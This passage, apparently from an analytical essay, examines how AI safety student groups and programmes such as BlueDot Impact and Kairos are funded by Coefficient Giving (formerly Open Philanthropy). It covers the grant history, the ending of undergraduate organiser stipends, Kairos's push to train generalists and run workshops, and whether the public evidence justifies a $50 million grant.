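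Organisers can fairly reply that an introductory course takes little of a student's time, and that machine learning skills are useful elsewhere. More jobs may also open up. One commenter under Bergal's post expected a lot of new money from Anthropic donors and growing public alarm, which would leave the field short of people and projects worth funding. The field can reasonably bet on this, but the student bears most of the risk if the money arrives late or pays for senior staff.

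The ethical problem therefore begins after the course, when an organiser suggests that someone turn down a job or leave university. Khoriaty gave up roughly $130,000 a year in salary, but he had already shown he could get an offer from Amazon. A student without a degree has a much worse fallback. Press reports make the risk look smaller than it is, because journalists who look for dropouts working in AI safety miss those who failed to get jobs there.

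Another commenter suggested that funders insure people they encourage to start field-building projects. If the project failed and the person couldn't find decent work, the funder would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years. The commenter thought funders would rarely pay out, since most such people could easily return to their old careers. Nobody in the discussion proposed the same for students, who would probably claim more often. A group that can't offer insurance can at least tell members, before they give anything up, how many people apply for each place.

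### Older criticism of effective altruism

Some complaints about AI safety groups are really about the effective altruism clubs they grew out of. Effective altruists used to urge top graduates to take highly paid jobs and donate the money, and critics objected that this drew graduates away from public service. AI safety groups ask for people's work instead of their donations, so that criticism mostly doesn't apply to them.

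Ahmed recommends the work of Mollie Gleiberman, a graduate student who distinguishes "public EA", with causes that outsiders find reasonable, from "core EA", with more contested ideas about AI. The complaint is that people arrive for the public causes and are led towards the core ideas. Mukobi's path from animal welfare to AI looks a little like this. A group with AI safety in its name would struggle to do the same, and his invitation to Stanford students openly mentioned "human extinction", though not effective altruism. New members may still not know which movement a group came from or who pays for it, and an organiser could tell them in two sentences on the sign-up page.

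According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), scholars blamed AI safety's ties to effective altruism for ideological homogeneity and the exclusion of outsiders, and the field has since broadened to include technical governance and the safety of whole systems. Student groups have also broadened, and now offer policy courses and include members who never joined an effective altruism club. But the push to start new groups still begins with a list of top universities, and many groups still teach from the same few curricula.

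People in effective altruism also objected to steering newcomers into new careers too early. *How avoiding drastic career changes* argues that newcomers should first learn to trust their own reasoning and understand how the movement compares causes. That advice applies equally to AI safety groups, though anyone who expects very capable AI by 2028 will find it hard to follow.

The harshest version of the old criticism is that the movement is a pyramid scheme. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* applies the phrase to AI safety's multiplier argument, because if everyone recruited others, nobody would do the work. The comparison is unfair in one respect because a pyramid scheme takes its recruits' money and these courses are free. Alumni of Georgia Tech's group have also gone on to research jobs and fellowships. The label would fit a group whose most successful members mostly went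 on to recruit more organisers. A group could check this by listing what its alumni now do.

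## How funders changed what they pay for

Critics often object to the groups' donors, and most of the known money comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It has funded student organisers, BlueDot Impact and Kairos, and its support for the last two has grown very fast. A large grant is good evidence that the funder believed in a programme, because the money could have gone elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the programme worked. A second, larger grant may only mean that the funder still believed in the programme or had more to spend.

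### The grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2024 | Student organisers, effective altruism groups included | $6.8 million | Three calendar years | About $2.3 million |
| August 2024 | BlueDot Impact | $5.0 million, apparently reduced later to $2.5 million | Two years | $2.5 million, or $1.2 million after the change |
| 2024 | Kairos | $0.89 million | Not given | Unknown |
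| 2025 | BlueDot Impact | $25.6 million | Three years | $8.5 million |
| 2026 | Kairos | $50 million | Two years | $25 million |

The first row comes from Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*, which lists more than 100 places where the funder supported groups, so the average was under $68,000 per place over the whole period. The list combines AI safety groups with clubs for effective altruism, rationality and other subjects, and gives no separate total for AI safety. It includes Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, which the AI Safety Seeding Initiative counted in July 2026 as having no AI safety group. The money there either went to other kinds of club or paid for AI safety groups that did not last.

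There are two published figures for BlueDot's 2024 grant. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* gives £3,867,018, then worth about $4.98 million. A copy of the funder's database in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* gives $2,468,511 and notes a change in February 2025. The second figure is almost exactly half the first, so the funder may have dropped the second year because it was planning a larger grant. Good Ventures, the foundation that is Coefficient Giving's main source of money, lists that larger grant at $25,649,888. BlueDot's annual support rose by a factor of either three and a half or seven, depending on which 2024 figure is right. Open Philanthropy had also supported BlueDot in July 2023. All of this was general support, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, so only part of the money went to the courses.

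The two Kairos grants are even harder to compare. The first paid for advice, workshops, residencies and mentoring for AI safety groups, according to Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support*. By the time Kairos (2026) announced the $50 million, it was also running the research programme SPAR, paying the groups' expenses, holding career workshops and training people for jobs outside research. Kairos presumably received other money in between, so its budget probably grew more gradually than the two figures suggest.

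Coefficient Giving's total AI safety budget was also growing. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. Coefficient Giving gave over $400 million in 2025 and planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026. When a budget more than doubles in a year, a programme can get a bigger grant even if the funder doesn't think more highly of it. The $25 million a year for Kairos is about a sixth of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team granted in 2025, but only about 2.5% of the AI safety spending planned for 2026.

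### Paying students to organise

Before 2022, the Centre for Effective Altruism paid many of the students who ran effective altruism groups. It then closed its programmes for selected universities and referred organisers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy. *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* announced a similar change by a second funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund. Soon, most students who wanted to be paid for organising could apply only to Open Philanthropy.

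In August 2022, Bergal and Zabel of Open Philanthropy explained why it had decided to fund a wider range of groups, including ones devoted to AI safety. Zabel thought that most of her colleagues had come to care about AI risk through the philosophy of effective altruism, and so had built a recruiting system around it. She doubted that anyone starting afresh would choose that route. Most people already think human extinction would be terrible, she argued, and someone who believes it might happen this century needs "no fancy philosophy" to want to prevent it.

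Zabel also defended paying organisers well. She was fairly confident that raising an hourly rate from $20 to $35 would be worth the money if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average. For one student working ten hours a week for thirty weeks, the raise costs $4,500 a year, or $90,000 for each additional very strong group, so she evidently valued such groups highly. She based this on the funder's survey of people in the field, in which some universities' groups received far more credit than others. The survey could not show that higher pay would turn an average group into a strong one. She called higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years.

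Bergal was selective about whom to fund. By August 2022 the programme had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had assessed directly. She wanted organisers who cared about the truth and understood their subject. She was wary of ambitious organisers who lacked these qualities, because they could misrepresent the ideas to more people. She preferred groups with a small core and a lot of serious discussion to groups that put most of their effort into recruiting.

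### The end of undergraduate stipends

In late 2024 the funder made two changes, effective after 31 December. It passed effective altruism groups back to the Centre for Effective Altruism and stopped offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants from any kind of group, including AI safety groups. Rose, who announced the changes, wrote that AI safety groups would still get money for food, events, retreats and sometimes offices, and that full-time staff who were not students could still get a salary. An edit in January 2025 added that graduate students could still receive stipends.

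For AI safety groups, this was a cut in pay, but the money for activities continued. Effective altruism groups lost more. The Centre for Effective Altruism took over their expenses and the salaries of two full-time organisers, but did not set up a way to pay part-time organisers. Its grants also allotted set amounts to particular kinds of expense, whereas Open Philanthropy had let groups spend more freely.

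Rose called the decision on stipends "tough and non-obvious". The funder had surveyed organisers and found that pay increased their motivation, their hours and how effective they thought they were. The increases were "not enormous" but still substantial, and some could not have organised at all without pay. But organisers also reported that other students mildly or moderately disliked the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning them. Rose didn't want students who were already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend their pay as well.

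Zabel anticipated this complaint in 2022 but played it down. She preferred explaining unconventional spending to giving it up for fear of disapproval, and she thought high pay would seem more natural in an AI safety group because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs. Two years later the funder stopped the stipends for AI safety undergraduates along with everyone else's. It still thought the groups were valuable, but it had changed its mind about how much it mattered how the spending looked.

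One commenter thought this was a mistake. If stipends were a good use of money, giving them up to look frugal would be wasteful, and organisers would have to explain why a club devoted to cost-effectiveness had rejected a cost-effective grant. Another commenter replied that the surveys did not show that stipends were cost-effective. Paid organisers may do more work than volunteers, but not enough to justify the cost, and a paid student may find it harder to persuade others to act out of altruism. The published evidence supports the second commenter better, because the funder reported more hours and motivation among paid organisers but did not report whether their groups produced more people who entered the field.

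The change also affected who could afford to organise. An organiser of an effective altruism group, replying to the Centre, said a grant had been the most important thing in starting the group, because they could not have studied, worked and organised at the same time. Another commenter cited a survey in which 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid jobs. Commenters suggested smaller stipends at normal student wages, or paying only students who needed the money. Either would have reduced the embarrassment without limiting the role to students with money.

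### The handover to Kairos

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed what remained of its university programme and gave Kairos responsibility for funding most AI safety groups. It wanted to hand over its small grants where another organisation was suited to making them, and it thought organisers needed more active support than it could provide. It said that this decision, like its earlier ones, did not reflect a change in its view of the groups' value.

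That claim is believable, because a funder that is losing interest usually reduces the money or lets a programme end, whereas Kairos promised groups about as much as they would have received before, with a similar standard for admission. The move also had an ordinary administrative reason. 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient Giving's grantmakers routinely say a shortage of staff limits how much they can give, so it makes sense for them to assess one organisation that handles requests for pizza and posters rather than assess dozens of those requests themselves.

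The disadvantage is that outsiders can see less. The old programme published a total for all its organisers, though it did not separate AI safety from the rest. Kairos has not published how much of the new grant it will pass on to groups.

### From doubt to expansion

Kairos once considered moving much of its work away from people early in their careers because it worried about short timelines. It now says it is "doubling down" on university groups because its most promising participants become useful much sooner than it had expected.

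Bergal had made a similar case in March 2026, in a post that first appeared on the blog Multiplier. She wrote that university groups and workshops for young people were still "extremely neglected relative to their historic impact". Her comparison depends on how much of that past success a new group could repeat. Before 2023, a student who worried about AI had few other places to go. Online courses, research programmes and the news now also draw students in, so a new group may deserve less of the credit when one joins the field. On the other hand, many more students now arrive already interested, and those on a campus without a group have nobody there to welcome them.

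Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant, and it planned to have 18 by the end of the year. It opened ten jobs, which give a rough idea of its plans:

| Area | Jobs | What Kairos plans |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 2 | New groups at top universities, regional organisers who each support several groups, residencies for organisers, more student-run events |
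| Workshops | 2 | Short residential events, including some for mid-career people and for biosecurity |
| Special projects | 2 | Quick projects that have no natural home elsewhere, with a large starting budget |
| SPAR | 1 | More places, and research managers to help new mentors |
| Generator Residency | 1 | Training for people who want jobs outside research |
| Kairos Labs | 1 | An incubator for new organisations, starting in early 2027 |
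| Talent operations | 1 | Matching people to jobs, and the shared database Talent Commons |

University groups are therefore one of seven areas. If Kairos spent as much on them each year as Open Philanthropy's fellowship spent on student organisers of every kind, that would be about 9% of the $25 million. The real share could be higher, since Kairos wants more groups and more staff for them. Even if all 18 employees earned $270,000, the top of the range Kairos advertised for senior staff in the San Francisco Bay Area, their pay would come to under $5 million a year, so most of the grant must be for running programmes, making grants, computing, events or further hiring.

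### The case for generalists

In April 2026, Kairos argued that AI safety organisations now had a greater shortage of generalists than of researchers. It used "generalists" to mean people who run programmes, recruit, manage projects, assist senior leaders or found organisations. It based this argument on two years of running training programmes, its own hiring, and conversations with about 30 leaders in the field. Kairos said that a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a job outside research may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet the basic requirements.

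Kairos blames the available training, having counted about 20 fellowships for researchers and seven for everyone else. Aspiring researchers can take a series of programmes that employers recognise, from BlueDot's courses to MATS, while aspiring programme managers can run a good student group and then hope for a job offer. Kairos estimated that only five to ten people a year were hired into field-building that way. Its total of roughly 300 non-research fellows also includes the student organisers in Pathfinder, most of whom still want to be researchers, so the number training for other jobs is lower.

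Kairos expected the shortage to get worse because donors were likely to give much more money, which somebody would have to turn into working projects, and because AI systems might automate safety research sooner than most other kinds of work. The second reason partly answers the objection from short timelines, because a student who could never catch up with AI systems at research might still be useful for organising people.

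A commenter who does this kind of work at a think tank covering dozens of subjects doubted that applicants needed so much background. The commenter said a good manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, while management is much harder to teach. A member of the Kairos team replied that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions every week, that newcomers tend to make the wrong ones, and that learning enough can take months and often fails. *AI safety is maturing*, a separate inquiry into the same shortage, supports the commenter's view in the case of senior people. Several of its participants thought an experienced professional could gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, but would need years to develop judgement and outside contacts.

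This disagreement affects whether employers should look for generalists in student groups. A student who has spent two years running a group is a good candidate if knowledge of the field is hardest to find. If management experience is scarcer, employers would do better to hire a 40-year-old who has run a department and give them an introductory course. The two views may apply to different jobs. Kairos says organisations can already hire outsiders for finance, law and personnel, and the think-tank commenter was describing larger, more established workplaces than most AI safety non-profits.

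Strict selection by employers may also cause some of the shortage. One reply came from a communications executive with over 20 years' experience who had taken courses, attended events and applied for jobs, and was still looking for people who had made the same move. One case can't show how common this is, but when hundreds of people apply and none qualify, the employer's requirements deserve as much attention as the applicants.

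The first new programme was the Generator Residency, which Kairos ran with the research centre Constellation from June to August 2026. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, the 27 residents' projects included supporting university groups, building a directory of talent and helping the heads of new organisations. Kairos said beforehand that it hoped to place most of the residents who were looking for jobs within 12 months of the residency's end, and few programmes in the field have publicly set such a clear target.

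The main consequence for an ordinary student group is that helping to run it may now do more for a student's career than it did in 2022, when the obvious next step was research. Groups may also want to advertise outside computer science. But organisers should not promise members that jobs outside research are easy to get, because hundreds of people apply for those too.

### Workshops as the step after a course

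Kairos took over the Global Challenges Project workshops in 2026 and concluded that short, in-person events were the best way it knew to get people already familiar with AI safety to start working on it full-time. It expected to run six workshops between June and November, each with about 30 people.

One career story in Bergal's post shows how this can happen. Max had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime. At a 2022 retreat he met someone who offered him a job teaching at a machine learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to be in the area for three days but stayed six weeks. The teaching led to an internship at Redwood Research and later to a job offer. Bergal guesses that events often work by making a career change seem like a real possibility to people who had only thought about it in the abstract, and that even events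 that aren't especially good can do this.

A workshop for people who are almost ready to move into the field will look more effective than the course that first interested them. Advertisers have the same problem when they credit a sale entirely to the last advertisement the customer saw. If a student takes a course in October, joins a reading group in February and leaves for a full-time job after a workshop in June, the workshop may have been necessary, or the student may already have been close to deciding. Kairos has published no comparison of workshop participants with similar people who did not attend.

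Workshops can lead to new groups as well as recruit from existing ones. The founders of the University of British Columbia group got the idea for it at one of these workshops. If a funder moved money from groups to workshops because workshops had better results, fewer people might be ready to attend workshops a few years later.

### Whether the evidence justifies the increase

Nobody has published an analysis that uses the results of earlier programmes to justify a grant of $50 million. The funder has private evidence, including cost-effectiveness estimates that Zabel said in 2022 were too sensitive to share, and the newer evaluation work that Rose cited in 2024. This evidence may be good, but 80,000 Hours describes AI safety grantmaking as less quantitative than other kinds, and usually based on a combination of rules of thumb, gut feeling, colleagues' opinions and the results of similar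 grants.

The public support for the increase also comes from fewer independent sources than it seems. Coefficient Giving pays for the programmes, and it surveyed people in the field partly to evaluate its own grants. Kairos reports good results and wants to expand, but it thanks Bergal and her team for "substantially shaping the strategy underlying our new plans", so their agreement that groups deserve more money is closer to one opinion than two. 80,000 Hours recommends this kind of work and discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. All three may still be right, and Coefficient Giving has a strong reason to find out what works.

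Advisers to the funder's 2020 survey used $150,000 as a rough test of a person's value to the field. That figure allows a rough calculation of how much the grant has to achieve.

| People who enter the field because of the grant | Cost for each |
|---|---|
| 80 | $625,000 |
| 333 | $150,000 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 |

The first row uses the number of former participants whom Kairos found in full-time jobs after its first two years, and assumes that none would have got there otherwise. At that rate, the new grant would look expensive. To match the advisers' $150,000, Kairos would have to bring in about 333 people of that quality who would not otherwise have come. The table understates the grant's value, because some of the money will help people already in the field or start new organisations. It also gives $150,000 the same value in 2026 as in 2020, although donors now have far more to give and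 may reasonably accept a higher price.

Past averages are a poor guide to what the next $25 million will do. The strongest groups grew up at a few unusual universities, and the campuses that still lack one may have fewer interested students or fewer researchers nearby. One reader replied to the announcement that they worried Kairos was trying too many new things at once and overestimating how well it could tell whether each was working. Another warned against growing too quickly and advised Kairos to be ready to dismiss people if it did.

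A third reader asked how Kairos would avoid training people who then help AI companies move faster. A student organiser answered that Kairos screens its applicants carefully, but this did not satisfy the reader, who wanted a programme that encourages people to leave a job if they come to think they are making things worse. Kairos has announced no such programme, though one would cost little compared with the rest of its plans.

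The best argument for spending the money now is that if AI systems become dangerous within a few years, money saved for a better-tested programme may arrive too late. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, says that when the funder lacks grantmakers, millions of dollars "just sit in an account for another year". By this argument, the funder should compare Kairos with the next plausible project, which probably hasn't been tested in a controlled study either.

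That argument is convincing about money, but less so about people. Kairos is hiring for ten jobs, most of them for the generalists it says are hard to find, and other organisations can't employ the good ones it hires. Its expansion would make the shortage worse if it produced fewer capable generalists than it employed.

The urgency also doesn't explain why so little of the evaluation is public. Paying all 6,000 applicants to SPAR's latest round $50 each to complete a follow-up survey would cost $300,000, or 0.6% of the grant, and Kairos could start the survey before the two years are over.
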